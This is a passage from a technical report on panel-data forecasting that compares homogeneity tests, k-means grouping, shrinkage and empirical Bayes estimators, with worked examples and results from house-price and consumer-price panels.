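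The test assumes that the noise is independent across units and uncorrelated over time. If the regressors do not depend on past noise, this version requires only that √N/T² go to zero, so N can be much larger than T. When the regressors include lagged outcomes, Lu and Su note that Pesaran and Yamagata proved the test valid only for panels where N grows no faster than T.

The main weakness is that Δ depends on estimating the variance of the individual slope estimates correctly. Suppose positive correlation over time in both the noise and the regressor makes that variance 20% larger than the formula implies. With 362 units and one regressor, Δ then averages about 2.7, and the test usually rejects even though all slopes are equal.

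A correct rejection of equal slopes can also be of little use to a forecaster, because pooling may still beat separate estimation. It does in the earlier one-regressor example at T = 25, yet with 362 units Δ would average about 7.6, so the test would almost always reject equal slopes.

### The split-sample test

Patton and Weller use separate periods to form the groups and to test them:

1. Estimate each unit's coefficients on the first part of the sample and run k-means on the estimates.
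2. Keep the memberships and estimate the coefficients again on the second part.
3. Test whether the groups' average coefficients differ in the second part.

If all units have the same coefficients, k-means forms the groups from first-period estimation errors, which say nothing about second-period errors. The groups are then as good as fixed in advance for the second part, and the ordinary test works. With one coefficient and two groups, the statistic is

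t = (θ̃_1 − θ̃_2)/√(v_1 + v_2),  with v_g = (1/N_g²) Σ v̂_i summed over the units in group g,

where θ̃_g is the group's average estimate in the second part and v̂_i is the estimated variance of unit i's estimate there. Under homogeneity, t is approximately standard normal. With G groups and K coefficients, the corresponding Wald statistic has a chi-squared distribution with K(G − 1) degrees of freedom.

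The basic version assumes that units are independent and that the noise is independent across the two parts of the sample. If the noise is correlated over time, Patton and Weller suggest using the first and second halves of the sample with a gap between them. The noise doesn't have to be normal, and its distribution can differ across units. If the groups differ only in their averages and there are many units, two periods are enough.

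The value of G does not affect the test's validity under homogeneity, and it had little effect on power in the simulations. With 30 units split between two true groups and observed over 50 periods, testing with five groups instead of two reduced the rejection rate only from 21% to 20%. A forecaster who tries several values of G can multiply the smallest p-value by the number of values tried.

In simulations with no groups, the test rejected in 3% to 8% of runs at the 5% level. Without sample splitting, the same test rejected in at least 99% of runs in every design.

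The split-sample test loses power because each step uses only part of the data. For example, a panel might have 362 units, 25 periods, and two equally large groups whose slopes differ by 0.2, with noise and regressor variances of 1. If the halves are equally informative, t would average about 1.9, while the dispersion statistic Δ would average 3.4. Different splits of the same sample can also give different results. The test's advantage is that it shows which groups still differ in new data.

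Patton and Weller applied the test to regression coefficients from 1,743 US equity mutual funds. They regressed each fund's daily returns on four factors, such as the return on the whole market and the difference in returns between small and large companies. They formed eight groups from the 1999 coefficients and tested them on data from 2000, which gave a p-value below 0.001. The largest group's average coefficient on the market was 0.91 in 1999 and 0.88 in 2000, and the average for the group with almost no exposure to the market stayed near zero. These results are good evidence that funds differ persistently, but they do not show that there are eight distinct types.

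### Selective inference

Selective inference uses the whole sample both to form the groups and to test whether they differ, and corrects the p-value for the choice of groups. The corrected p-value is the probability that homogeneous data would produce a difference at least this large, given that the data would have led to the same groups. An ordinary p-value leaves out that condition.

Akgün and Okui test any set of q linear restrictions Rθ = r on the group means, such as equality of one coefficient across all groups. They start from the ordinary Wald statistic,

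W = (Rθ̂ − r)′Ω̂⁻¹(Rθ̂ − r),

where Ω̂ is the estimated variance of Rθ̂. The ordinary test compares W with a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The selective p-value is

p = P(χ²_q ≥ W | χ²_q is in 𝒯),

where 𝒯 is the set of values of W that would have given the same groups. To find 𝒯, the method shifts the outcomes so that the group means move closer together or further apart, and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. It keeps the values of W for which the algorithm, started from the same random memberships, makes the same assignments in every round. The boundaries of 𝒯 come from quadratic inequalities, so there is no need to rerun the algorithm for each value.

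For example, suppose two estimated slopes are 8 standard errors apart, so W = 64. The ordinary p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵. But if the algorithm would have formed different groups whenever the gap was below 7.8 standard errors, 𝒯 contains only values above 60.8. If the true slopes were equal, a value in that range would have a 20% chance of being at least 64, so the selective p-value is 0.20 and there is no evidence of a difference.

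The result is exact if the noise is normal with a known, equal variance and the regressors are fixed. It holds approximately if N is fixed and T is large enough for the individual estimates to be close to normal, but the theory does not cover a growing number of units. The groups don't have to be separated, or even exist, because the hypothesis is about the average true coefficients of the units the algorithm grouped together. With a robust variance estimate, the noise can be correlated over time and across units.

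The correction makes some confidence intervals much longer. In the simulation with 120 identical units and 20 periods, the selective intervals after two-step k-means averaged 0.73 in length, compared with 0.18 for the ordinary ones, but they contained the true value 94% of the time. When both slopes differed between two groups, the selective intervals averaged 0.70 in length, although the ordinary intervals already had 93% coverage. But the selective tests rejected the false hypotheses in at least 91% of those runs. The gaps between groups in those runs were one or two noise standard deviations, much larger than the 0.5 gap between slopes of 0.2 and 0.7.

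Requiring the same assignments in every round, rather than only the same final groups, makes 𝒯 easier to compute, but extra conditions like this can reduce power. Wan and colleagues remove a different condition. With several coefficients, the difference between two group means has a direction as well as a length, and the standard method holds the direction fixed. They average over the possible directions instead, which increased power in their simulations. Their test compares two estimated groups at a time and requires only that the individual estimates be approximately normal. These estimates can come from the generalised method of moments, which handles lagged outcomes and regressors that are correlated with the noise. Because the test starts from individual estimates, it doesn't work for panels with fewer periods than regressors, but Akgün and Okui have a version for such panels.

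### Growth clubs under ordinary and selective tests

Akgün and Okui used their method to test for convergence clubs among 53 countries from 1951 to 2023, with data from the Penn World Table. They regressed each year's growth in income per person on the previous year's income. A negative coefficient means that a country grows more slowly as it gets richer, and the coefficient's size measures the speed of convergence. A second version of the regression added human capital, investment, government consumption and population growth. They used panel clusterwise regression to sort the countries into two to eight clubs, with 10,000 random starts for each number of clubs.

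The ordinary test rejected equal coefficients for essentially every number of clubs in both versions. Without controls, the selective test did not reject for any number. With controls, it rejected for three, four and five clubs, with p-values of 0.001, 0.006 and 0.010, but the evidence was weak for two clubs and for six or more. Multiplying the smallest p-value by seven, to correct for the seven numbers tried, gives 0.007, so there is still evidence that countries differ in the version with controls.

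With four clubs, the tests of individual coefficients gave these p-values:

| Coefficient equal across clubs | Ordinary test | Selective test |
|---|---|---|
| Previous income (speed of convergence) | below 0.001 | 0.945 |
| Human capital | below 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Investment share | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Government consumption share | below 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Population growth | below 0.001 | 0.009 |
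| Intercept | below 0.001 | 0.046 |

The ordinary tests suggest that the clubs differ in every respect, including the speed of convergence. The selective tests support differences in how growth relates to the other variables, but they give no evidence of different convergence speeds, the difference most central to the idea of convergence clubs. The clubs also don't correspond to income levels, since one includes India and Kenya as well as Norway and the United States.

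The p-values for four clubs are probably somewhat too small. Akgün and Okui focused on four partly because the selective test had rejected equality there, and the test corrects for the choice of memberships but not for the choice of G. The test also relies on approximate normality. In the convergence results, income per person is so persistent that the estimated coefficient on its previous level may be far from normally distributed even after 73 years.

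A small selective p-value also does not mean that an effect is large. The smallest club contains Venezuela, Bolivia and Panama, and its estimated convergence coefficient is −0.0008, with a standard error of 0.0032. The ordinary p-value for a coefficient of zero is 0.81, but the selective one is 0.024. Akgün and Okui read the selective p-value as evidence of convergence in that club, but the estimate is only a quarter of a standard error from zero. The selective p-value is low because nearly all values of W that would have produced the same clubs are smaller than the observed one. For forecasting growth in these three countries, a coefficient of −0.0008 is practically the same as zero.

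## How grouping changes forecast error

The excess MSFE of a grouped forecast depends on how far θ̂_h, the estimated mean of group h, lies from the true coefficients of the units assigned to that group.

### Three sources of error

Take one coefficient and a forecast-period regressor whose square averages 1 and is unrelated to the coefficients. Let b̄_h be the average true coefficient of the N_h units in estimated group h. Their average excess MSFE is

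(1/N_h) Σ (θ̂_h − b_i)² = (θ̂_h − b̄_h)² + (1/N_h) Σ (b_i − b̄_h)².

The cross-product drops out because the deviations b_i − b̄_h sum to zero. The term (θ̂_h − b̄_h)² is the error in the group mean. The other term is the variance of the true coefficients among units that share a forecasting equation, and it can have two causes. Write b_i = θ_{g_i} + ξ_i, where ξ_i is the unit's deviation from the mean of its true group. If these deviations are unrelated to the assignments, then

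excess MSFE = error in the group mean + cost of misclassification + leftover differences within groups.

The error from misclassification is the variance of θ_{g_i} within the estimated group, and the error from leftover differences is the variance of ξ_i. In the exact latent group model, every ξ_i is zero. If the coefficients vary continuously, there are no true groups, so all the variance within an estimated group comes from leftover differences. With several coefficients, the same split holds if we weight squared distances by the average of z_i z_i′.

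In the example of six cities with slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, k-means put every city in its correct group. The group means were 0.22 and 0.68, so the excess was 0.0004, all from error in those means. Separate estimation had an average squared error of 0.0121. When noise lowered city D's estimate to 0.40, k-means grouped D with A, B and C. The average excess of the grouped forecasts rose to 0.034, of which 0.031 came from misclassification and 0.003 from error in the group means. The average for separate estimation rose to 0.023, so misplacing one city out of six was enough to make grouping less accurate than separate estimation.

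### Short panels need grouping most and support it least

If the forecaster knew each unit's group and the members of each group shared their coefficients, the average excess MSFE would be about GKσ²/(NT). That is G/N of the excess under separate estimation, Kσ²/T, or 1.1% of it with four groups in the house-price panel. The reduction is largest when T is small. Pesaran and colleagues note that their results on pooled forecasts apply directly to groups known in advance, such as industries or states, if each group is large and its members' shocks are only weakly correlated.

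However, σ²/T also determines how often an estimate falls on the wrong side of a group boundary. With two equal groups a distance d apart, misclassification adds d²p(1 − p) to the mean squared error, where p is the probability of misclassifying a unit. In a very short panel, p approaches one half and the added error approaches d²/4, the same as under full pooling.

Suppose a large panel has two groups of units, with slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, and a noise variance of 1. With 25 periods, separate estimation has an excess forecast error of 0.040. Two-step k-means lowers it to 0.029, of which 0.024 comes from misclassification and 0.005 from estimated group means that are too far apart. Knowing the group memberships would remove almost all of the 0.040, and k-means achieves only 28% of that reduction. With 100 periods it achieves 84%, but the excess from separate estimation is then only 0.010. With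 four periods, k-means lowers the excess from 0.25 to 0.18, while pooling all units lowers it to 0.06.

Errors in the group means and in group membership also tend to rise together. Dzemski and Okui take their proofs to suggest that estimates of the group means become less precise as units become harder to classify, and that these estimates converge slower than root-NT but faster than root-N when slightly too many units are misclassified.

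### The best weight between individual and pooled forecasts

Grouping is one compromise between separate estimation and pooling. A simpler one gives the individual forecast a weight w and the pooled forecast a weight 1 − w. The part of the forecast error that comes from the coefficients is then

w z_i′(b̂_i − b_i) + (1 − w) z_i′(b̂_pool − b_i).

In a large panel with regressors unrelated to the noise, the two errors are uncorrelated, because one comes from the unit's own noise and the other from its deviation from the average coefficients. Write V for the excess MSFE of the individual forecast and H for that of the pooled one, whose formulas we already have. The excess of the combination is

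w²V + (1 − w)²H.

Its derivative, 2wV − 2(1 − w)H, is zero at

w* = H/(H + V),

and the excess at this weight is HV/(H + V). This is lower than both H and V whenever neither is zero. It also equals w*V. Pick and Timmermann write that last equality for the whole MSFE, but it holds only for the excess, since no choice of weight can reduce the noise variance.

In the earlier one-regressor example with 25 periods, V is 0.04 and H is 0.0225, so the best weight on the individual forecast is 0.36, and combining lowers the excess to 0.0144. The gain is largest at the break-even point, where V equals H and combining halves the excess of either method. If one method's excess is nine times the other's, combining reduces the smaller excess by only 10%.

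### Why this is linear shrinkage

With one regressor, z_i cancels from the weight. Let s² = σ²/(qT) be the variance of an individual estimate and ω² the variance of the true coefficients. The combined forecast then uses the coefficient

b̂_pool + w*(b̂_i − b̂_pool), with w* = ω²/(ω² + s²).

Every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards a common value, so this is linear shrinkage. Koenker and Gu (2024), in *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist*, explain where the fraction comes from with an argument they take from Stigler. If we plot each unit's true coefficient against its estimate, the best straight line for predicting the true coefficient from the estimate has a slope of ω²/(ω² + s²), because only the estimates contain noise. This line is the best linear rule whatever the distribution of the coefficients. If the coefficients and noise are both normal, no other rule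 has a lower average squared error.

The forecaster has to estimate w*. The James–Stein family of estimators does this from the spread of the estimates. The version that shrinks towards the sample mean uses

w = 1 − (N − 3)s² / Σ(b̂_i − b̄)²,

where b̄ is the average estimate. With normal noise of known variance it has a lower total expected squared error than the individual estimates for any true coefficients, provided there are at least four units. It need not help any given unit. For the original six cities w is 0.81, and the average squared error falls slightly, from 0.0121 to 0.0118. The slope for city D moves from 0.54 to 0.52, further from its true value of 0.70.

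With several regressors, combining forecasts and shrinking coefficients are no longer the same thing. Empirical Bayes methods treat the coefficients as draws from a distribution and estimate that distribution from the panel. The version that Pesaran and colleagues use multiplies the unit's own estimate by the matrix

(I + σ_i² Q_i⁻¹ Ω⁻¹/T)⁻¹

and gives the rest of the weight to the average estimate. Imprecise coefficients therefore shrink more than precise ones. A combination of forecasts has a single weight, but that weight changes with z_i. In the earlier example with an intercept and a slope, it is 0.56 when the regressor is at its mean and 0.41 when it is two standard deviations away. The combination's excess in the second case is 0.082, and the matrix version has 0.080, so the choice hardly matters there.

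How the forecaster estimates Ω matters more. The raw spread of the estimates includes estimation noise, and using it in the one-regressor example would raise the weight on the individual estimate from 0.36 to 0.61 and the excess from 0.0144 to 0.0183. Pick and Timmermann give a correction that subtracts the average estimation variance. The correction can produce a negative weight in small samples, so the forecaster has to keep the weight between 0 and 1. The empirical Bayes formula above uses the uncorrected spread. With one regressor and many equally noisy units, this formula's weight on the individual estimate never falls below about one half, even when all units have the same slope.

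Lagged outcomes add a further complication, because the bias they cause makes the errors of the individual and pooled forecasts correlated. Pesaran and colleagues then use

w* = (H̄ − C)/(H̄ + V̄ − 2C),

where H̄ and V̄ are averages over the units and C is the average product of the two coefficient errors. All units get the same weight, which lets the forecaster estimate it from the whole panel instead of from one short series.

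### Two equal groups, worked through

We can now compare grouping with the alternatives in one example. Half of a very large panel has one slope and half has another, a distance d apart. The only regressor has mean zero and variance 1, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Define

u = d√T/σ,

the gap between the groups in standard errors of an individual estimate. All excess MSFEs below are in multiples of σ²/T.

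Individual estimation has an excess of 1 by construction. Pooling has an excess of u²/4, which is the variance of the slopes, and linear shrinkage with the best weight has an excess of u²/(4 + u²).

For two-step k-means, measure slopes from the overall average. Its centres at fixed T have two parts, which we met earlier: the average true slope in the upper estimated group, a = (u/2)(1 − 2p) with p = Φ(−u/2), and the average estimation error there, e = √(2/π) exp(−u²/8). The error in the group mean is e, and the variance of the true slopes inside each estimated group is u²/4 − a². Hence

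excess MSFE of k-means = e² + u²/4 − a².

At u = 2, for example, e is 0.484 and a is 0.683, which gives 0.234 + 0.534 = 0.77. The table's figures are calculated from these formulas, not taken from a published study. The second column converts u into periods for slopes of 0.2 and 0.7 with σ = 1.

| u | Periods | Individual | Pooling | Two-step k-means | Linear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
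| 0 | no gap | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 16 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 36 | 1 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 144 | 1 | 9.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Panel clusterwise regression would have the same excess, since X_i′X_i is practically the same for every unit.

K-means begins to forecast better than pooling near u = 1.8, even though it still misclassifies 19% of the units there. Pooling has an excess of u²/4, so by the formula for k-means, grouping has the smaller excess exactly when a exceeds e, meaning that more than half of the distance between the two estimated centres is real. The same condition applies to slope distributions other than the two-point one whenever k-means splits a large, symmetric panel into two equal halves.

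K-means forecasts better than shrinkage only once u reaches about 2.8, when about 8% of units are in the wrong group. For slopes of 0.2 and 0.7, that takes 32 periods, compared with 12 to beat pooling. Between 12 and 32 periods, a forecaster who compares grouping only with pooling and separate estimation would choose grouping, even though shrinkage would forecast better.

Beyond u = 2.8 the advantage of grouping grows quickly. Linear shrinkage pulls all the estimates towards a single centre, and as the groups move apart it pulls less, so its estimates move back towards the individual ones. *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems* (2021) likewise says that when parameters form two clumps, it is better to shrink each clump separately than to shrink everything towards a common mean. The gain can still be small relative to the total MSFE. With 60 periods and the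 same slopes, the excess is 0.40 for k-means and 0.79 for shrinkage, but dividing both by 60 leaves a difference of about 0.6% of the total.

The average also combines very unequal errors. At u = 3, the 93% of units in the correct group have an excess of 0.003 each, and the 7% in the wrong group have 9.4 each. A forecaster who cares about the worst forecasts as well as the average may therefore want a larger gap before grouping.

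K-means performs much better when the groups are equal in size. If u = 4 but only 5% of the units belong to the upper group, k-means places its boundary 0.6 standard errors above the large group's slope, so it splits that group instead of isolating the small one. Its excess rises from 0.37 with equal groups to 1.14, which is worse than individual estimation. The excess is 0.76 for pooling and 0.43 for linear shrinkage.

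### Hard and probabilistic assignment

K-means introduces two avoidable errors in this example. Its centres include the average estimation error e, and it assigns a unit near the boundary the full mean of one group.

The error in the centres is the easier one to correct. Srinath and Venkataramanan (2016), in *Cluster-Seeking James-Stein Estimators*, split the estimates at their overall average and then adjust the mean of each half. For the upper half they use

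average of the upper estimates − s² n_δ/(2δN_upper),

where N_upper is the number of estimates in the upper half and n_δ is the number within a small distance δ of the split. The correction is large when many estimates lie near the boundary, because sorting by noise is then common. In their simulations, leaving it out gave significantly higher errors. In our example the correction removes e, and the excess at u = 2 falls from 0.77 to 0.53.

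After the correction, the method shrinks each estimate towards the adjusted mean of its half. If the groups are unequal in size, the overall average can fall inside the larger group, and the method can then do worse than individual estimation. To address this, a proposed hybrid estimates the loss of this method and of shrinkage to a single mean, and uses the one with the lower estimated loss. As the number of units grows, the hybrid's risk is no higher than the lower of the two methods' risks.

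The all-or-nothing assignment needs a different remedy. If a mixture model with two equally likely groups is right, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a unit belongs to the upper group as

P(upper) = 1/(1 + exp(−ux)),

where x is the unit's estimate, in standard errors above the midpoint. The forecaster can average the two group slopes with these probabilities. Suppose u = 2 and x = 0.25. The unit then has a 62% chance of belonging to the upper group, and the weighted slope is 0.24 standard errors above the midpoint. K-means would use 1.17.

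The weighted slope has the lower expected error for a simple reason. For any slope c that the forecaster might use,

E{(c − b_i)² | data} = Var(b_i | data) + (c − E(b_i | data))².

The variance is the same for every c, so the best choice of c is the conditional mean, which is the probability-weighted slope. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.94 for the weighted slope and 1.79 for the k-means centre. Hard assignment adds little error only when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

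This table, also calculated for this report, shows how much each correction changes forecast error. The last two columns are calculated as if the forecaster knew the distribution of the slopes well enough to compute the weights, as would be possible in a very large panel.

| u | K-means | K-means groups, corrected means | Probability weights | Linear shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
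| 1 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

With corrected means, grouping overtakes shrinkage at about u = 2.4 instead of u = 2.8. Probability weights are never worse than shrinkage, but at u = 1 the extra modelling they require brings practically no improvement.

Probabilities help most when the groups differ in size. Koenker and Gu describe an example by Robbins with u = 2, in which the forecaster must assign each unit to one of two groups. If three quarters of the units belong to the upper group, the best boundary is 0.55 standard errors below the midpoint, and moving it there lowers the loss from misclassification by about 20%. K-means always cuts midway between its centres. In the case with 5% of units in the upper group and u = 4, correct probability weights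 would have an excess of 0.10, compared with 1.14 for k-means.

### Estimating the probabilities

The forecaster must also estimate the group means and shares, usually by maximum likelihood with the EM algorithm, which alternates between updating the membership probabilities and the group parameters. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013) argues that k-means generally finds components that overlap less than EM's, which is consistent with the exaggerated gap between k-means centres. *Soft clustering analysis of galaxy morphologies* (2010) uses simulated data from two overlapping normal groups to show that weighting by membership probability removes this bias.

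These gains depend on the mixture model being correct. If the noise has heavier tails than the model assumes, for example, the model will assign a unit with an extreme estimate to one group with far too much confidence. The group means are also hard to estimate when the groups overlap heavily.

A forecaster can avoid choosing the number of groups by estimating the whole distribution of the coefficients. Koenker and Gu recommend doing this by nonparametric maximum likelihood, which is a convex optimization problem. The estimated distribution puts all its probability on a limited number of points, and that number grows only like log N if the true distribution has thin tails. The estimate is discrete even when the true distribution is continuous, so the number of points is not evidence of real groups, although the points resemble group means.

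Another route needs no estimate of that distribution at all. With normal noise, Tweedie's formula gives the conditional mean as

E(b_i | b̂_i) = b̂_i + s² f′(b̂_i)/f(b̂_i),

where f is the density of the individual estimates across units. The formula moves each estimate towards values where estimates are more common. If f is normal, this is linear shrinkage, and if f has two separate humps, each estimate moves towards the nearer one. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, extend it to short panels with lagged outcomes. They prove for a basic dynamic panel that, as N grows, the resulting forecasts have asymptotically the same risk as forecasts made with knowledge of the true distribution. Their result also covers the case in which all units have the same coefficient.

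Other methods keep explicit groups but use soft assignments. Mugnier mentions a fuzzy-clustering procedure by Lewis and colleagues that works well in simulations, although its large-sample properties are unknown and the user must supply the number of groups, G. *Forecasting with Bayesian Grouped Random Effects in Panel Data* (2020) develops a Bayesian version for large collections of short series. It draws the groups from their posterior distribution and lets the forecaster state in advance which units probably belong together.

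### If the coefficients vary continuously

Suppose instead that the true slopes are normally distributed with the same variance as before, u²/4. The columns for individual estimation, pooling and linear shrinkage stay the same because they depend only on that variance, but the k-means column changes completely. Linear shrinkage is now the best possible rule.

Let r be the share of the variance of the estimates that lies between the estimated groups. The group centres then have a variance of r(H + V). On average a fraction H/(H + V) of each centre's distance from the overall mean is real and the rest is noise. The error in the group means is therefore rV²/(H + V), and the variance of the true slopes left inside the groups is H − rH²/(H + V). Adding the two gives

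excess MSFE of k-means = rV + (1 − r)H.

The excess forecast error under k-means is a weighted average of the excess errors under separate estimation and pooling, so it can never be lower than the smaller of the two. For normally distributed estimates, r is 0.64 with two groups, 0.81 with three and 0.92 with five.

| u | Two real groups | Normal slopes, two groups | Normal slopes, five groups | Linear shrinkage |
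|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.45 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 2.09 | 1.24 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 3.91 | 1.64 | 0.90 |

At u = 1, this measure is almost the same for the two kinds of panel. At u = 4, the excess of two-group k-means is nearly six times as large with normal slopes as with real groups. Shrinking the group means towards the overall mean can recover most of the loss. With five groups at u = 2, it lowers the excess from 1.00 to 0.54, slightly above the 0.50 for shrinkage without groups.

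Many panels probably lie between these extremes, with distinct groups whose members still differ a little. Suppose u = 6 and the slopes within each true group are normal with a variance of 0.5, on the same scale. The excess error of k-means then rises from 0.05 to 0.66. The increase exceeds 0.5 because the differences within groups also put more units on the wrong side of the boundary. K-means still forecasts better than linear shrinkage, which has an excess error of 0.90, but its advantage is much smaller.

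The result for normal slopes assumes that k-means sorts units by the same estimates it then averages. Grouping units using other data can make the groups more informative. Bonhomme and colleagues simulated 1,000 workers over 5 to 50 periods, with a continuous trait that affected both wages and the decision to work. They grouped workers by average wages and participation, then estimated how much having worked in the previous period lowers the cost of working. Their estimate was less biased than the fixed-effects estimate, which used only the participation decisions.

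They were estimating a parameter common to all workers, not forecasting, but the same reasoning applies to a panel of cities. If the ease of building new homes affects both how prices respond to recent growth and how much a city builds, construction data can help group the cities. The groups then contain information missing from the price regressions.

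## Pooled, individual and shrinkage forecasts compared on real panels

In the worked examples, two-step k-means overtook pooling well before it overtook shrinkage. A grouped forecast that beats pooled and individual regressions on real data may therefore still be less accurate than shrinkage. In the January 2026 version of their house-price study, which also forecasts consumer prices, Pesaran and colleagues include several kinds of shrinkage but no estimator that finds groups. The bank forecasts by Liu and colleagues don't include one either, and Kutta and colleagues compare only pooled and individual estimation.

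### The eight methods

Pesaran and colleagues use individual, pooled, fixed effects and random effects regressions. Like the pooled and fixed effects regressions, the random effects regression gives all units the same slopes, but it treats their intercepts as random draws and shrinks each one towards the average. Three further methods combine forecasts. The first combines individual and pooled forecasts using the same weight for every unit, the second does the same with individual and fixed effects forecasts, and the third combines individual and pooled forecasts using a separate weight for each unit.

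The eighth method is the empirical Bayes estimator from the previous section. Written in terms of precision, it is

b̂_i,EB = (X_i′X_i/σ̂_i² + Ω̂⁻¹)⁻¹ (X_i′X_i b̂_i/σ̂_i² + Ω̂⁻¹ b̄).

Here b̄ is the average of the individual estimates and Ω̂ is their covariance matrix across units. The matrix X_i′X_i/σ̂_i² measures how precise the unit's own estimate is, and Ω̂⁻¹ measures how close the units are to the average. In the one-regressor example with 25 periods, the unit's own estimate gets a weight of 0.61, so an estimate of 0.50 and an average of 0.20 give a coefficient of 0.38.

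Shrinkage of this kind takes little computing time. Pick and Timmermann timed several methods on 500 units and 20 periods, with one lagged outcome as the regressor. Combining individual and pooled forecasts took about 3.5 times as long as the individual forecasts alone. A fully Bayesian method that draws the coefficients by repeated simulation took over 1,000 times as long. Pesaran and colleagues found that the forecasts of a fully Bayesian method depended heavily on the choice of prior distributions.

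### Simulated panels

Pesaran and colleagues simulated the model

y_it = α_i + β_i y_i,t−1 + γ_i x_it + e_it

with 100 units, 20, 50 or 100 periods, and 10,000 runs of each design. They varied how much the coefficients differ. In the mildest design only the intercepts differ, with a variance of 0.5. In the strongest, the intercepts have a variance of 1, the β_i are spread evenly over an interval of width 1, and the γ_i have a variance of 0.2.

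The table gives each method's average MSFE divided by that of the individual forecasts, so values below 1 are improvements. The regressors in the forecast period are one standard deviation from their means, and the coefficients are drawn independently of x_it.

| Differences between units | T | Pooled | Fixed effects | Empirical Bayes | Combination, one weight | Combination, unit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
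| Intercepts only | 20 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Intercepts only | 100 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All coefficients, moderate | 20 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| All coefficients, moderate | 100 | 1.24 | 1.16 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All coefficients, strong | 20 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| All coefficients, strong | 100 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

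Pooling is best or close to best when the panel is short and only the intercepts differ, but it can raise the MSFE by more than half when the panel is long and the slopes differ. Empirical Bayes did no worse on average than individual estimation in any design. The unit-specific weights did best with 20 periods and strong differences between units. This is somewhat surprising, because their formula assumes regressors unrelated to past noise, which the lagged outcome violates.

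The simulated units also form two loose groups, with an average intercept of 2/3 in one half of the panel and 4/3 in the other. However, the intercepts within each half have a standard deviation of at least 0.71, larger than the 0.67 gap between the two averages. K-means would have little chance of finding these groups, so the design would favour shrinkage even if the comparison had included a grouped estimator.

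### House prices and consumer prices

The consumer price panel contains up to 187 components of the US consumer price index, monthly from January 1967 to December 2022. Pesaran and colleagues forecast each component's inflation one month ahead from its own values 1, 2 and 12 months earlier, a common factor extracted from all the series, and two interest rate measures. They used a 60-month moving window, which gave up to 599 forecasts per series. Inflation is much less predictable than house price growth in the other panel. The pooled regression explains only about 20% of the variance of inflation in the estimation sample, compared with over 80% for house price growth.

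In the table, "beats individual" is the share of series on which a method has a lower MSFE than the individual forecasts. "Worst" is the share on which it has the highest MSFE of all eight methods.

| Method | Houses: MSFE ratio | Beats individual | Worst | Consumer prices: MSFE ratio | Beats individual | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1 | – | 57% | 1 | – | 44% |
| Pooled | 0.920 | 61% | 16% | 0.878 | 44% | 40% |
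| Random effects | 0.924 | 62% | 0.3% | 0.880 | 51% | 0% |
| Fixed effects | 0.936 | 59% | 25% | 0.883 | 51% | 17% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.3% | 0.892 | 98% | 0% |
| Individual and pooled, one weight | 0.920 | 94% | 0% | 0.930 | 73% | 0% |
| Individual and fixed effects, one weight | 0.937 | 92% | 1% | 0.935 | 79% | 0% |
| Individual and pooled, unit weights | 0.921 | 94% | 0.6% | 0.897 | 97% | 0% |

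For house prices, empirical Bayes has the lowest average error and almost never gives the worst forecasts. A 10% gain over separate estimation is large for this panel. With five coefficients and 60 quarters, the usual approximation implies that separate estimation raises the MSFE by 8% of the noise variance, so even perfect coefficients would lower the MSFE by less than 8%. The actual increase must have been larger, perhaps because the approximation assumes that forecast periods resemble the estimation window. That assumption fails when coefficients estimated during a boom are used to forecast a bust.

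For consumer prices, pooling has the lowest average error but is less accurate than individual estimation on more than half of the series. This is possible because the ratio divides one average MSFE by another, so volatile series get more weight than stable ones. A large improvement on a few volatile components, such as fuel, can outweigh small losses on many others.

The results also depend on the period. Pesaran and colleagues separately examined forecasts where the individual equation predicted a value close to its average in the estimation window. Among these forecasts for house prices, pooling raised the MSFE by 16%, while empirical Bayes lowered it by 4.5%. But empirical Bayes beat the individual forecasts in only 52% of areas in these quarters, so most of its advantage comes from less typical conditions.

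They used a panel version of the Diebold–Mariano test to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Its null hypothesis is that two methods have the same expected squared error, averaged over units and periods. The test averages the difference in squared errors over the units in each period, then divides the mean of the resulting time series by a standard error that allows for correlation over time. Averaging over units first keeps shocks that hit many areas in the same quarter from making the result look more certain than it is.

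All seven alternatives were significantly better on average than individual forecasts in both panels. For house prices, pooling and the one-weight combination with pooling had the same average gain, but the test statistic was −9.5 for pooling and −22.9 for the combination, so the combination's gain was much steadier over time.

Tests on single series show that the gains are unevenly spread. Among the consumer prices, pooling was significantly better than individual estimation for 35 series and significantly worse for 60, while empirical Bayes was significantly better for 134 and worse for none. In the house-price panel, pooling was significantly better for 60 areas and worse for 6, and empirical Bayes was significantly better for 209 and worse for 2. If the methods were equally accurate, about nine of the 362 areas would show a significant loss by chance, so only the consumer prices give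 clear evidence that pooling makes forecasts worse for particular series.

### Average error and the worst-served unit

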